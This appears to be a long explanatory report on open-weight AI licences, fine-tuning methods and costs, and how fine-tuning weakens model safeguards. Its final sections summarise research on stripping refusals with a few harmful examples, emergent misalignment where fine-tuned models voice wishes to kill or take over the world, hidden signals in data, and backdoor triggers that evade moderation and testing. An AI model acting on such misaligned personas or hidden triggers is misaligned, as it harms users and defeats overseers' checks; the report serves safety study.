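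Lambert thinks many companies will ignore the Muse licence. He says almost nobody complies with the display rules that Meta and Moonshot attached to earlier models, and he expects Meta to pursue only egregious violations. He considers the licence complex and unproven in court. Because its terms extend to outputs, he finds it unclear whether a company can safely use Muse Spark Open to generate training data for another model.

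Copyright covers human creative work, and courts have not settled whether it covers model weights, which a computer sets during training. If it doesn't, a developer may have to rely on contract law and show that the user agreed to the terms. Meta prepared for this in the Llama 4 licence, under which anyone who uses the model accepts the agreement. Moonshot's K3 licence follows the MIT form, which grants permission with conditions, and has no such clause. Moonshot could therefore find it harder to enforce the licence against someone who got the weights from a third party.

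Hosts appear to take K3's hosting clause more seriously, since some have signed revenue-share agreements with Moonshot. On the day Moonshot published the weights, Willison counted seven providers offering the model on OpenRouter. Hosts have to advertise their models to sell them, so Moonshot can see who is selling K3 and check whether they have an agreement. A missing label is much harder to spot, because a product that runs on a fine-tuned derivative, as Cursor's programming tool did with a Kimi model, can look the same as one built from scratch.

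Developers answer critics mainly by pointing out that few companies have to pay or ask permission. Meta describes the Muse licence as having "limited commercial terms", which let many developers use the model for free. Moonshot exempts internal use, and its hosting clause doesn't cover ordinary products. K3's hosting clause does apply to resellers, but they needn't be large, so the claim that such thresholds bind only large resellers is only partly true of K3. One user on Moonshot AI's download page argued that a company earning less than $20 million a year could hardly afford to run K3 anyway, and put the hardware at around $1 million. If so, almost no companies benefit from the exemption for small hosts.

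The developers' answer is weaker for Muse Spark Open. Only companies above the threshold need a separate licence, but the use policy binds every user and the display rule applies to products of any size. A small software firm that fine-tunes the model must comply with both and work out what the terms on outputs mean for any data it generates.

Lambert says licences have not so far determined which models people adopt, but he considers a complicated one an unnecessary risk for a developer trying to win back users. The risk is greatest with cautious customers, since a company that never reads the licence is unaffected unless the developer sues. A bank whose lawyers do read it may prefer a slightly weaker model under Apache 2.0, so Meta's terms may drive away some of the customers most likely to comply with them.

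## How does a customer fine-tune a model on its own machines?

A company can download a model's weights and start work once its lawyers accept the licence. The training run may take only hours, but engineers first have to choose a base model, prepare examples and pick a method. Afterwards they have to test the fine-tuned model, deploy it, and keep it up to date as the business and the available models change.

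### Choosing a base model and preparing the data

The insurer from the earlier sections wants a model that turns claim letters into records. Its engineers should build the test first. They set aside 1,000 old letters and the records clerks made from them, then run several candidate models on those letters with written instructions and no further training. They use the scores to choose a starting model and decide whether they need to fine-tune at all.

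Harder tasks call for more elaborate tests when choosing a base model. Anysphere, the American start-up that makes the programming tool Cursor, chose the base model for Composer 2 partly by measuring how well each candidate predicted Cursor's own code, according to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). The company also tested the candidates' coding knowledge and considered how efficiently each would run.

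Many developers publish two versions of a model, one trained only to predict text and one also trained to follow instructions. The instruction-trained version suits the insurer because it needs fewer examples to learn a new format. A company with a very large body of its own documents is better served by the version trained only to predict text.

The customer also has to check the files. DoorDash, an American food delivery company, told two US House committees that it accepts only secure file formats and checks each model file against its cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file (Uren, 2026, *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*). These precautions can catch tampering after publication, but not a fault that the developer trained into the model.

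Preparing the data often takes longer than training. Two clerks may have filed the same kind of leak under different headings, and a model trained on both will copy the inconsistency. Some old records cite policy clauses that the insurer has withdrawn. The engineers also remove bank details and other personal data, since a model can memorise its training examples and repeat them. They put all the letters about one claim in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the model could score well by recognising a claim it saw in training, without having learned the task.

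### Four methods

**Supervised fine-tuning** trains the model on examples of the right answer. The training software goes through the clerk's record one token at a time and checks the probability the model gave to the token the clerk wrote. The penalty, called the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39, and if training raises the probability to 0.8, the loss falls to 0.22. This method fits the insurer well because it has thousands of finished records and wants more like them.

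**Continued pretraining** uses the same loss as the original pretraining to train the model to predict every token of the company's manuals, reports or code. The model picks up vocabulary and facts that the base model lacks, but this takes a great deal of text. MiniMax's Arabic model took more than a trillion tokens. An insurer's policy documents might come to a few million, and its engineers could more easily search them and paste the relevant passages into each request. Continued pretraining also doesn't teach a model to answer in a particular form, so engineers usually add supervised fine-tuning afterwards.

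A model fine-tuned only on a company's documents can lose general abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Engineers reduce it by mixing in general text. The best mixture would include the developer's original training data, but most developers of open-weight models keep that private, so customers have to use public text instead.

**Reinforcement learning** trains the model on scores instead of right answers. The model attempts a task several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Suppose the insurer gives one point to a record with the correct claim type, date and clause, and four attempts at one letter score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average is 0.5, so the software makes the two attempts above it more likely and the other two less likely.

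This method suits tasks such as repairing software, where a computer can check the result but there is more than one way to reach it. It uses far more computing power than learning from examples, and it depends on a score that rewards what the company wants. While training Composer 2, Cursor's engineers noticed the model leaving long stretches of reasoning in code comments, or using only the command line when it had other tools. They monitored for such habits and occasionally added rewards to correct them.

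**Low-rank adaptation (LoRA)** limits how many numbers training changes. Engineers can combine it with any of the other three methods. It is the usual way to make adapters, including those that customers train with Tinker.

### The arithmetic of an adapter

Most of a model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, called matrices. In ordinary fine-tuning, the software adjusts every number in a matrix W. In LoRA, it leaves W alone and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W:

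W' = W + BA

W' is the matrix that the adapted model uses. The adapter can change more numbers than it trains. For example, if B is the column (1, 2, 0) and A is the row (0.1, 0, 0.3), their product is a table with the rows (0.1, 0, 0.3), (0.2, 0, 0.6) and (0, 0, 0), so six trained numbers determine nine changes. Every row of changes here must be a multiple of A, which limits the changes the adapter can make.

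Engineers loosen this limit by giving B more columns and A as many more rows. That number is the rank, *r*. For a matrix with *m* rows and *n* columns, LoRA trains r × (m + n) numbers where ordinary fine-tuning trains m × n. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 16:

- **Ordinary fine-tuning:** 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers.
- **LoRA:** 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 numbers, or about 0.8% as many.

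At two bytes per number, the whole matrix takes up about 34 megabytes and its adapter about 0.26 megabytes. The software normally starts B at zero, so the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the base model and changes during training. The company can later add BA to W permanently or keep the adapter as a separate file. An insurer with separate adapters for claims and complaints needs only one copy of the base model.

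Rank 16 is often enough for a narrow task like the insurer's. A company that wants to teach the model a new language or a huge body of code may need a higher rank, or may have to train all the weights, as Cursor did during reinforcement learning.

### Chips and memory

A model runs fast only if its weights fit in the chips' memory. Training every weight takes more memory, because the software also stores the latest adjustment to each weight and two running averages of past adjustments. At two bytes each, these four numbers take eight bytes per weight. The table gives the minimum number of Nvidia H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each, needed to train each of three models this way.

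| Model | Weights | Memory to hold the weights | Memory to train all of them | H200 chips to hold | H200 chips to train |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8, small version | 27 billion | 54 GB | 216 GB | 1 | 2 |
| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | 1.6 TB | 6.5 TB | 12 | 47 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 22.4 TB | 40 | 159 |

Compression lowers these figures. K3's download is 1.56 terabytes, or a little over half a byte per weight. Holding it in memory still takes 12 H200s, and since suppliers commonly sell such chips in servers of eight, a customer would need two servers. The figures don't include the memory needed for the text or the calculations in progress.

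LoRA makes the small Qwen model much easier to train. The insurer would need 54 gigabytes for the frozen weights and perhaps two more for an adapter of the proportions above, so one chip would be enough. A variant called QLoRA reduces memory use further by compressing the frozen weights, typically to half a byte each, while the adapter trains.

Many customers still rent, mainly because a chip costs the same whether or not it is busy. At an assumed $3 an hour, one H200 would cost the insurer $2,160 for a 30-day month. Sending its 5,000 letters to Moonshot's API would cost about $68. At those prices, the insurer would need to handle about 160,000 letters a month before its own chip was cheaper, even with no staff costs.

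An insurer that rents bare servers still controls the weights and the training. It can instead upload its adapter to a hosting provider, which can run one copy of the base model for many customers, load each customer's adapter as requests arrive, and charge by the token. This is cheaper for a small user, but the provider handles the insurer's letters.

Airbnb, which has far more text to process, also uses outside machines. It runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American service providers' infrastructure, and one fine-tuned model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The figures come from the November report by the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026). The committees found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per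 token as Chinese ones, but Uren points out that they compared API prices and did not calculate the cost of self-hosting.

### Testing, deployment and upkeep

After training, the insurer's engineers test the fine-tuned model on the 1,000 letters they set aside. They should compare it with the base model and a strong closed model, and give both of those the best instructions they can write, because poor instructions would make the fine-tuned model look better than it is.

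A small difference in accuracy may be luck. If the derivative gets 92% of the records right and a closed model gets 90%, the two-point lead is weak evidence that the derivative is better, because the uncertainty on the gap is about 1.3 points either way when the engineers treat the results as independent samples. The engineers can learn more by looking only at the letters where the models disagree, or by testing more letters.

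They also need to test the model on tasks it wasn't fine-tuned for, because fine-tuning can damage other abilities, including the model's refusal of harmful requests. The insurer might then run the fine-tuned model alongside its clerks for a few weeks, compare the results, and keep the previous version ready in case the new one fails.

The model will get worse at the job even though its weights stay the same, because the insurer will start selling new policies and customers will write about damage that no old letter mentions. Engineers therefore need to keep checking a sample of recent records, add the corrected ones to the training set, and retrain from time to time.

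### Mistral Forge

Few insurers employ people who have done all this before. Mistral sells them the tools and expertise through Forge, which it announced on 17 March 2026. *Introducing Forge* describes a system for training models on a company's internal documents, code and operating records.

Forge supports most of the methods above. A customer can continue pretraining on its own data, use supervised fine-tuning, and apply reinforcement learning with scores based on its own policies or tests. Mistral AI also lists LoRA and QLoRA among its custom training techniques. VentureBeat also mentions direct preference optimisation (DPO) and a variant called ODPO. In DPO, the customer supplies two answers to the same question and marks the better one, and training makes that answer more likely relative to the other. DPO helps when staff find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one.

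Training can run on Mistral's machines or entirely in the customer's own data centre. Elisa Salamanca, Mistral's head of product, told VentureBeat that Mistral sees none of the data when training runs in the customer's data centre. Mistral charges these customers a licence fee for the platform and nothing for computing. They can also pay for help preparing data and for "forward-deployed scientists", Mistral researchers who work alongside the customer's team. Mistral has published no prices. A customer that brings in these scientists will presumably let them see some of its data, so Salamanca's assurance applies best to customers that run the platform alone.

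Salamanca said no competitor sells embedded scientists as part of a training platform. Amazon offers experts to help customers build custom models, but through a separate team.

Mistral names six organisations that have trained models with it: ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines; DSO National Laboratories, a Singaporean defence research body; Ericsson; the European Space Agency; HTX, which develops technology for Singapore's police and other home-affairs services; and the IT company Reply. Three projects show the kind of work involved:

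- **Ericsson** had Mistral adapt its Codestral coding model to translate code from an old in-house language. Engineers doing this by hand needed six months to learn the language, and a migration took a year.
- **A hedge fund** with its own programming language for financial models worked with Mistral on a set of tests, and Mistral then used reinforcement learning to improve the model's scores on them.
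- **A public institution** wanted to fill gaps in damaged ancient manuscripts, and its researchers now use the resulting model.

In each case the base model had been trained on little or none of the customer's material, so further training had an obvious advantage over instructions. But the accounts come from Salamanca and include no test scores. For Ericsson, she said only that the result was faster and more scalable.

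When Forge launched, it worked only with Mistral's own models, though Salamanca said support for other open models would follow. A customer that wants to adapt K3 or Muse Spark Open would have to wait for that support or use other tools.

### Amazon's Nova Forge

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a similarly named service, Nova Forge, with a different arrangement for the weights. It is built on Nova, Amazon's family of closed models. According to AWS's *Introducing Amazon Nova Forge*, customers can start from versions of Nova saved early, midway or late in its training, and mix their own data with Amazon's curated data. This mixing lets customers address catastrophic forgetting more directly than customers of open-weight models usually can.

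Customers can also adjust the model's safety and content settings and connect their own scoring programs for reinforcement learning, such as chemistry software that rates a molecule's design. AWS argues that ordinary fine-tuning comes too late in a model's development to embed specialised knowledge deeply, though it has an interest in saying so because it sells access to earlier versions. Salamanca makes much the same argument for Forge, and she told VentureBeat that most customers of Mistral's earlier supervised fine-tuning service got only as far as a trial.

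The training runs on AWS, and the customer then imports the model into Amazon Bedrock, where only the customer's account can use it. VentureBeat reports that Amazon calls these custom models "Novellas". Amazon's documentation describes no way to export the weights, according to Info-Tech Research Group, an advisory firm. WorkOS, a software company, says that Amazon doesn't provide the weights and that the models can't run outside Bedrock. Okoone's *AWS introduces nova forge for tailored AI models* calls the result "portable", but the only deployment it describes is through Bedrock.

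A Nova Forge customer controls the data and much of the training but never holds the model. If it leaves Amazon, it can take its documents, tests and scoring programs, but it has to train again elsewhere. Okoone, citing CNBC, gives a starting price of $100,000 a year, and AWS's *Nova Forge access and setup* says that Amazon must approve each subscription. A customer that trains with Mistral Forge on its own servers has the model files there, but the contract should settle whether it may keep using them after the licence ends.

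### How Cursor built Composer 2

Cursor's Composer 2, released in March 2026, is the best-documented case of a company turning an open-weight model into a commercial product. Cursor started with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion weights and uses 32 billion at a time. It first continued pretraining the model on mostly code, then did a short phase of supervised fine-tuning on selected programming tasks.

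Cursor had tested this preparation on a smaller model, a 30-billion-weight version of Qwen, to check that it was worth the expense. It trained three copies on different amounts of text, then gave all three the same reinforcement learning. Copies that predicted code better before the reinforcement learning scored higher after it.

Cursor then trained Kimi K2.5 with reinforcement learning on tasks that imitated real Cursor sessions and used the same tools. It penalised long answers, with the penalty rising fastest at the beginning, so that the model would finish easy jobs quickly and spend effort on hard ones. It also trained the model to summarise its work when its context window was nearly full. Summaries that left out something important tended to lead to failed tasks, and the low scores made the model less likely to write such summaries.

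Even Cursor did not do this entirely on its own machines. Fireworks AI, a hosting provider, ran the model to generate practice attempts, while Cursor's training system calculated the weight changes and sent them to Fireworks. The main training job used chips in three regions of the world.

Cursor's launch announcement did not mention Kimi, the base model. A developer known as Fynn discovered the connection within hours by routing the Cursor app's traffic through a program on his computer, which let him read the requests it sent. VentureBeat reports that the model's identifier included "kimi-k2p5-rl". Fynn's post drew 2.6 million views. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, confirmed the connection, and co-founder Aman Sanger said not naming the base model was a mistake.

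Robinson said Moonshot's training of the Kimi base accounted for about a quarter of the computing power that went into Composer 2, and Cursor's own training accounted for the rest. Nobody outside the companies has checked the figure.

K2.5's licence had a display clause like K3's, and VentureBeat thought Cursor might not have complied with it at first. Moonshot didn't complain, and in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) it congratulated Cursor and explained that Cursor used the model through Fireworks "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". The statement confirmed that Cursor had permission, but it didn't mention the display clause, so what the clause would have required of Cursor remained unclear. Cursor promised to name its base model next time, and its technical report credits Kimi K2.5.

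### Does fine-tuning beat a stronger closed model?

Cursor's report also contains the most detailed measured comparison of a fine-tuned open-weight model with closed models that were given only instructions. Cursor tested the models on CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' work, and on two public programming tests. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved. Where Cursor gives two scores, the one in parentheses is the model developer's own.

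| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Kimi K2.5, its base model | 36.0 | 65.1 (73.0) | 47.3 (50.8) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 (77.8) | 58.0 (65.4) |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 (75.1) |

Training raised the model's score on Cursor's own kind of work by 25 points, moving it from far behind Opus 4.6 to slightly ahead. The gain was much smaller on SWE-bench Multilingual, where Composer 2 scored less than a point above the score Moonshot reported for the unmodified model. GPT-5.4 scored higher than Composer 2 on all three tests.

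CursorBench gives Composer 2 a legitimate advantage. Cursor trained the model with the same tools and style of task that the test uses, while the closed models had no training with either. Customers benefit from fine-tuning in the same way, so the result is a fair guide to what Cursor's users would notice. It is weak evidence of how the model would do in another company's software.

Cursor reports that Composer 2 completes a task for about as much as smaller closed models, or larger ones set to lower effort. But it compares its own cost of running the model with the prices other companies charge, which include their profit, and it leaves out the cost of training. Composer 2.5, released in May on the same Kimi base, costs $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, according to Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026). A faster version, the default for interactive use, costs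 six times as much. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, judged that Composer 2.5 rivalled Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 for a fraction of the price.

The results described earlier for Bridgewater's financial model and HUMAIN's Arabic model also suggest this, though the press account of the Bridgewater project doesn't include the model's size.

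In all three cases, a company with a stake in the result ran the test or helped run it. Companies also have little reason to publish projects in which a closed model with good instructions did just as well. So these results show that a fine-tuned open-weight model can match or beat a stronger one on a narrow task, but not how often it does. They are most persuasive for tasks like Cursor's, where the company has plenty of its own examples and can score the results automatically. The insurer has the examples, but a model without fine-tuning may handle its task well enough, and the insurer can find out only by trying one on its 1,000 test letters.

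### What ownership costs

The insurer's largest expense would be staff. An engineer at an assumed $150,000 a year, or $12,500 a month, would cost more than 180 times as much as sending the letters to Moonshot. The insurer could justify that only if it had many such tasks or couldn't let the letters leave its building. Cursor needed specialists who could write their own low-level chip software.

Tests also need updating. Cursor is on the third version of CursorBench. The median task is more than twice as large as in the first version, because programmers now give models bigger jobs and an old test would no longer separate good models from better ones. The insurer would have to pay experienced clerks to check new records each time its policies changed.

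The most awkward problem comes when a better base model appears. An adapter consists of corrections to one particular set of weights, so the insurer can't move it to another model and expect it to work. Moonshot released K3 four months after Composer 2 came out, and K3.1 Pro three months after that. Each time, a customer has to check whether the new model with plain instructions beats its old derivative, and if it does, repeat the training or give up the gain. It can reuse its data, tests and scoring programs, so careful companies treat those as the lasting asset.

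How long it takes to replace a model depends on how closely it is tied to other software. DoorDash told the House committees that it had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those on which it had spent at least $5,000 in computing. Bot Mutiny reports that DoorDash could replace most of them almost immediately, but that replacing one that is part of a larger system could take up to six months.

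Companies may also have to change base models for reasons unrelated to quality. Reuters' *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk* reports that Cursor told the committees it was considering moving away from Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". The Trump administration was meanwhile discussing a rule that would make American companies disclose their use of such models. Cursor has an alternative that most customers lack. Engadget's *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor* reports that SpaceX's $60 billion purchase gave Cursor access to a very large stock of chips, and that the two had released Grok 4.5, their first joint model, in July. On 30 November SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026), though users can still choose among several companies' models.

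According to Handy AI, Cursor's own training made up 85% of the computing behind Composer 2.5. If Cursor stops building on Kimi, it will lose the weights that training produced but keep the practice tasks and tests, which it could use to train a replacement.

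## What does fine-tuning do to a model's safeguards?

The insurer's training set contains letters about burst pipes and stolen bicycles. Training on it can still change how the model responds to requests for help with fraud, because the same weights produce both kinds of response.

Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests in a late stage called safety training. A developer that runs the model itself can also add filters and monitoring, but a customer who takes the weights gets only the refusals. Customers who fine-tune the model can weaken these refusals unintentionally or remove them deliberately. Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

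### Losing refusals by accident

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) drew attention to the problem with experiments in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They wrote 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies forbid, and had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5 for harm. Their harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5. They then fine-tuned OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo and the chat version of Meta's Llama 2 (7 billion weights) on popular collections of ordinary questions and answers.

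| Model | Training data | Harmfulness rate before | Harmfulness rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca (general instructions) | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly (general instructions) | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 | LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0% | 18.8% |

Both models still refused most of the requests. The losses were uneven, and malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the weaker categories.

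Researchers have since found the same effect in newer models. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained small Llama and Mistral models on Alpaca and Dolly after removing every safety-related question. They repeated each run five times with different random starting points, and compliance with harmful requests rose substantially for every pairing of model and dataset. *HyperSafe* (2026) reports that harmful answers rose from 1–5% before fine-tuning to 19–31% after. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) found substantial increases in versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 with 8 to 32 billion weights.

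Alpaca and Dolly cover many subjects, whereas the insurer has one narrow task. Earlier research concluded that well-meaning users were unlikely to produce a harmful model by training it for a specific job. *DataRx* (2026) disputes this, and suggests that the earlier work looked at models with unusually strong refusals and trained them cautiously. Fraser and colleagues summarise an experiment in which training on school mathematics problems made a Llama 2 model less safe.

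Fine-tuned models that people have published show smaller losses of safety. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, compared derivatives on Hugging Face with the models they came from, using 15 public tests. Eight relatives of a small Llama model scored on average 4.9 points lower on safety than the original, but one of them was the version from before Llama's instruction and safety training. The other seven lost 3.1 points on average. One lost 14.2, five lost between 1 and 6, and one gained 6.2. On requests for help with cyberattacks, the seven lost only 0.6 points on average. The Qwen derivatives showed no average loss of safety, though they refused more harmless requests than the original did. Han and Takahashi chose well-documented models, so their sample probably under-represents models made by careless amateurs.

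Medical models vary in the same way. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that UltraMedical was consistently safer than the model it started from, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe.

The 2023 finding is therefore still a valid warning, but customers can't use it to predict how much fine-tuning will weaken their own model's safeguards. Most of the open models in these studies had 32 billion weights or fewer, so the effect on a model the size of Muse Spark Open could be larger or smaller.

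### Removing refusals on purpose

Qi and colleagues also tested what happens when a customer deliberately fine-tunes a model to remove its refusals. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, raised its harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. Llama 2's rate rose from 0.3% to 50% with ten examples and to 80% with a hundred. Fraser and colleagues describe work from 2024 in which larger Llama 2 models and Mistral's Mixtral went from refusing every unsafe request to refusing about 1%.

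Newer models have not held up much better. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples was enough to make a small version of Google's Gemma 2 comply with more than 70% of the test attacks. A more capable Qwen model with 14 billion weights did just as badly.

Anyone who wants a model with weakened safeguards may not need to train it. Han and Takahashi searched Hugging Face and found derivatives that their makers had trained on harmful data, and others whose makers had removed the refusals. One model with its refusals removed scored only 1.9 points below the original on safety. Either the removal was incomplete, or the original was so small that it refused little to begin with.

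A model that stops refusing is not necessarily dangerous. Fraser and colleagues examined their fine-tuned models' answers to requests for hate speech. The Mistral model's answers became more toxic with training. The Llama model complied more often, but its answers were on average about as toxic as before, and some were essentially harmless. Refusal tests measure how willing a model is to answer, but the harm also depends on what the model learned in pretraining. The next section describes how developers can estimate that before release by removing the refusals themselves.

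### Why refusals are easy to lose

A model learns nearly everything it can do in pretraining, from trillions of tokens, some of them about poisons, fraud and break-ins. Safety training comes later, uses far less data, and mostly teaches the model when to decline, leaving that knowledge in place. Fine-tuning can therefore make the model answer harmful requests by weakening this recently learned habit, without teaching it anything harmful.

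*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) traces a model's habit of refusing harmful requests largely to the first few tokens of its answer. Each token depends on the ones before it, so an answer that opens with an apology continues as a refusal, while one that opens with "Sure" tends to continue as the model's pretraining would suggest. If safety training has made the model open with an apology for 99% of harmful requests, and fine-tuning on thousands of helpful answers lowers this to 75%, a quarter of harmful requests now get a real answer, even if the model writes the rest of its answers as before. The paper proposes a fine-tuning method that protects the model's choice of opening tokens, on the grounds that this makes refusals harder to get around.

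Research on speech-processing models supports the idea that fine-tuning weakens a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests more than its ability to recognize them. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that fine-tuning on harmless data suppressed refusals, although the models could still detect harmful requests internally.

Other evidence limits how far "a few tokens deep" can explain the losses. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined models' internal calculations during harmful answers and found that the signs of recognising harm became clearer the longer the answer went on. Shallow refusals also result from common training methods, and developers could choose better ones. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a standard method with one that presents safety examples in stages. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer, the staged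 method suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as the standard one. It also made models harder to trick by writing the start of the answer for them, but that is a different attack from fine-tuning.

Not every kind of further training weakens refusals. Fraser and colleagues had a model answer the Alpaca and Dolly questions itself, then trained it on its own answers. It became far less harmful than copies trained on the original answers, and one version was briefly safer than it had been before the training. So the damage comes mainly from material that is new to the model, in content or in style. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) offers a reason, finding that the weight changes that improve a task often point in the opposite direction from those that preserve safety. If that is right, a customer's task could weaken even deep safety training if it requires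 large enough changes to the same weights.

### Narrow training that changes unrelated behaviour

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Some answers expressed a willingness to kill people or a wish to take over the world, and none of this was in the training data. A copy trained on secure code didn't give such answers. Another copy, trained on requests that asked for the insecure code for teaching purposes, stayed much closer to normal. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that a study of open models found some misalignment even in the teaching version.

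How often a fine-tuned model gives misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that Betley's model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to eight questions that the researchers had picked because the answers were interesting, but only about 6% of the time to 48 questions that they had fixed in advance.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) stresses that a misaligned model of this kind can still refuse direct harmful requests while giving sinister answers to open-ended questions. A customer who retests only refusals could miss the misalignment.

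In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) repeated the experiment with bad advice instead of bad code. They trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on wrong answers about car maintenance, the model responded to a request for ways to make money quickly by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice, and correct advice caused none. Copies of GPT-4o without safety training became misaligned to a similar degree, which suggests that the cause is not just a loss of safety training.

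Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. One pattern, which they labelled "toxic persona", had grown stronger in the misaligned models. In ordinary text, it is active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model's answers malicious, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed the misalignment. Their explanation is that a model learns in pretraining to imitate all the kinds of people who write or appear in text. Bad advice is more likely from a bad character, so strengthening that character is an easy way to reduce the loss, but this also strengthens the character's other traits.

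Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations before the narrow training partly predicted how misaligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards, as one would expect if the training strengthens something already in the model.

Emergent misalignment is less common than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open-weight models twice each on the same kind of insecure code and scored their completions of 240 neutral sentence openings. Only two models became misaligned in both runs, DeepSeek V3.1 with 671 billion weights and a Qwen model with 235 billion, and three others did in one run. After training on insecure code, DeepSeek V3.1 described hunting down and killing someone who had betrayed it, whereas after training on secure code it wrote that it would "end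 the friendship".

They conclude that larger models are more susceptible, which matters for customers because the strongest open-weight models are now larger still. But Wang and colleagues and Schreiber and Goldstein describe other research that produced high rates of emergent misalignment in much smaller models by training them on bad advice. A model with 14 billion weights reached 40%, and a Qwen model with 32 billion weights reached about 42% after training on bad medical advice, though it showed none after training on insecure code. The threshold of 200 billion weights therefore probably applies to training on insecure code and not to emergent misalignment generally.

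This misalignment also takes a lot of bad data. Wang and colleagues saw mild misalignment when 25% of the health advice in a training mixture was wrong, or when 75% of the code was insecure. They warn that smaller amounts could still do harm, since the toxic persona pattern was already stronger at 5%. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained six small models on bad advice mixed with ordinary chat data, and only one became clearly misaligned. The insurer's old records contain some withdrawn policy clauses, but the risk is small if its engineers clean the data as described earlier. The risk is higher for a company that trains on unchecked advice from a public forum.

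A misaligned model also seems fairly easy to repair, at least on the surface. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code, and almost all the misaligned answers disappeared. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, but left the model more inclined to write insecure code, so some effect of the original training remained. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports that later harmless training only partly repaired models that handle images.

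Schreiber and Goldstein suggest stopping training sooner. In five of the seven runs where open models became misaligned, a version saved earlier in training had at least 90% of the new skill and no measurable misalignment. But they worked out when to stop by comparing each version with a matching model trained on secure code, which a customer wouldn't normally have. Zhang and colleagues tried different training schedules and found no strong examples of a model that learned the task equally well and stayed better aligned, so stopping early may not work for every kind of data.

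### What a vendor can catch

A vendor that runs the fine-tuning itself can check the customer's data and test the resulting model, but a developer can do neither when customers fine-tune the weights on their own machines.

Checks on fine-tuning data can miss harmful examples. Qi and colleagues ran their 100 harmful examples through three automatic moderation tools. At best, the tools flagged 17% of the harmful requests (OpenAI's tool) and 27% of the answers (Detoxify, a free tool). OpenAI's own check on fine-tuning data flagged none of the examples. GPT-4 flagged all 100 when asked to judge them, so OpenAI could have built a better check even in 2023. But the researchers also wrote ten examples with no toxic content, which neither the tools nor GPT-4 flagged. Training on those ten raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 0% to 87.3%. The researchers told OpenAI about their results before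 publishing, and its checks may have improved since.

Data checks can't be expected to stop the Alpaca or Dolly datasets, which contain nothing wrong. Some data can also carry a problem that no reader would see. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 write sequences of numbers. They removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, but a model trained on the rest could still become misaligned.

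Testing the finished fine-tuned model catches more, since it doesn't depend on how the customer modified the model. But a customer can train a model to misbehave only when a request contains a secret phrase. Qi and colleagues trained such a model, and its harmfulness rate was 4.2% on their normal test and 63.3% when the phrase was added.

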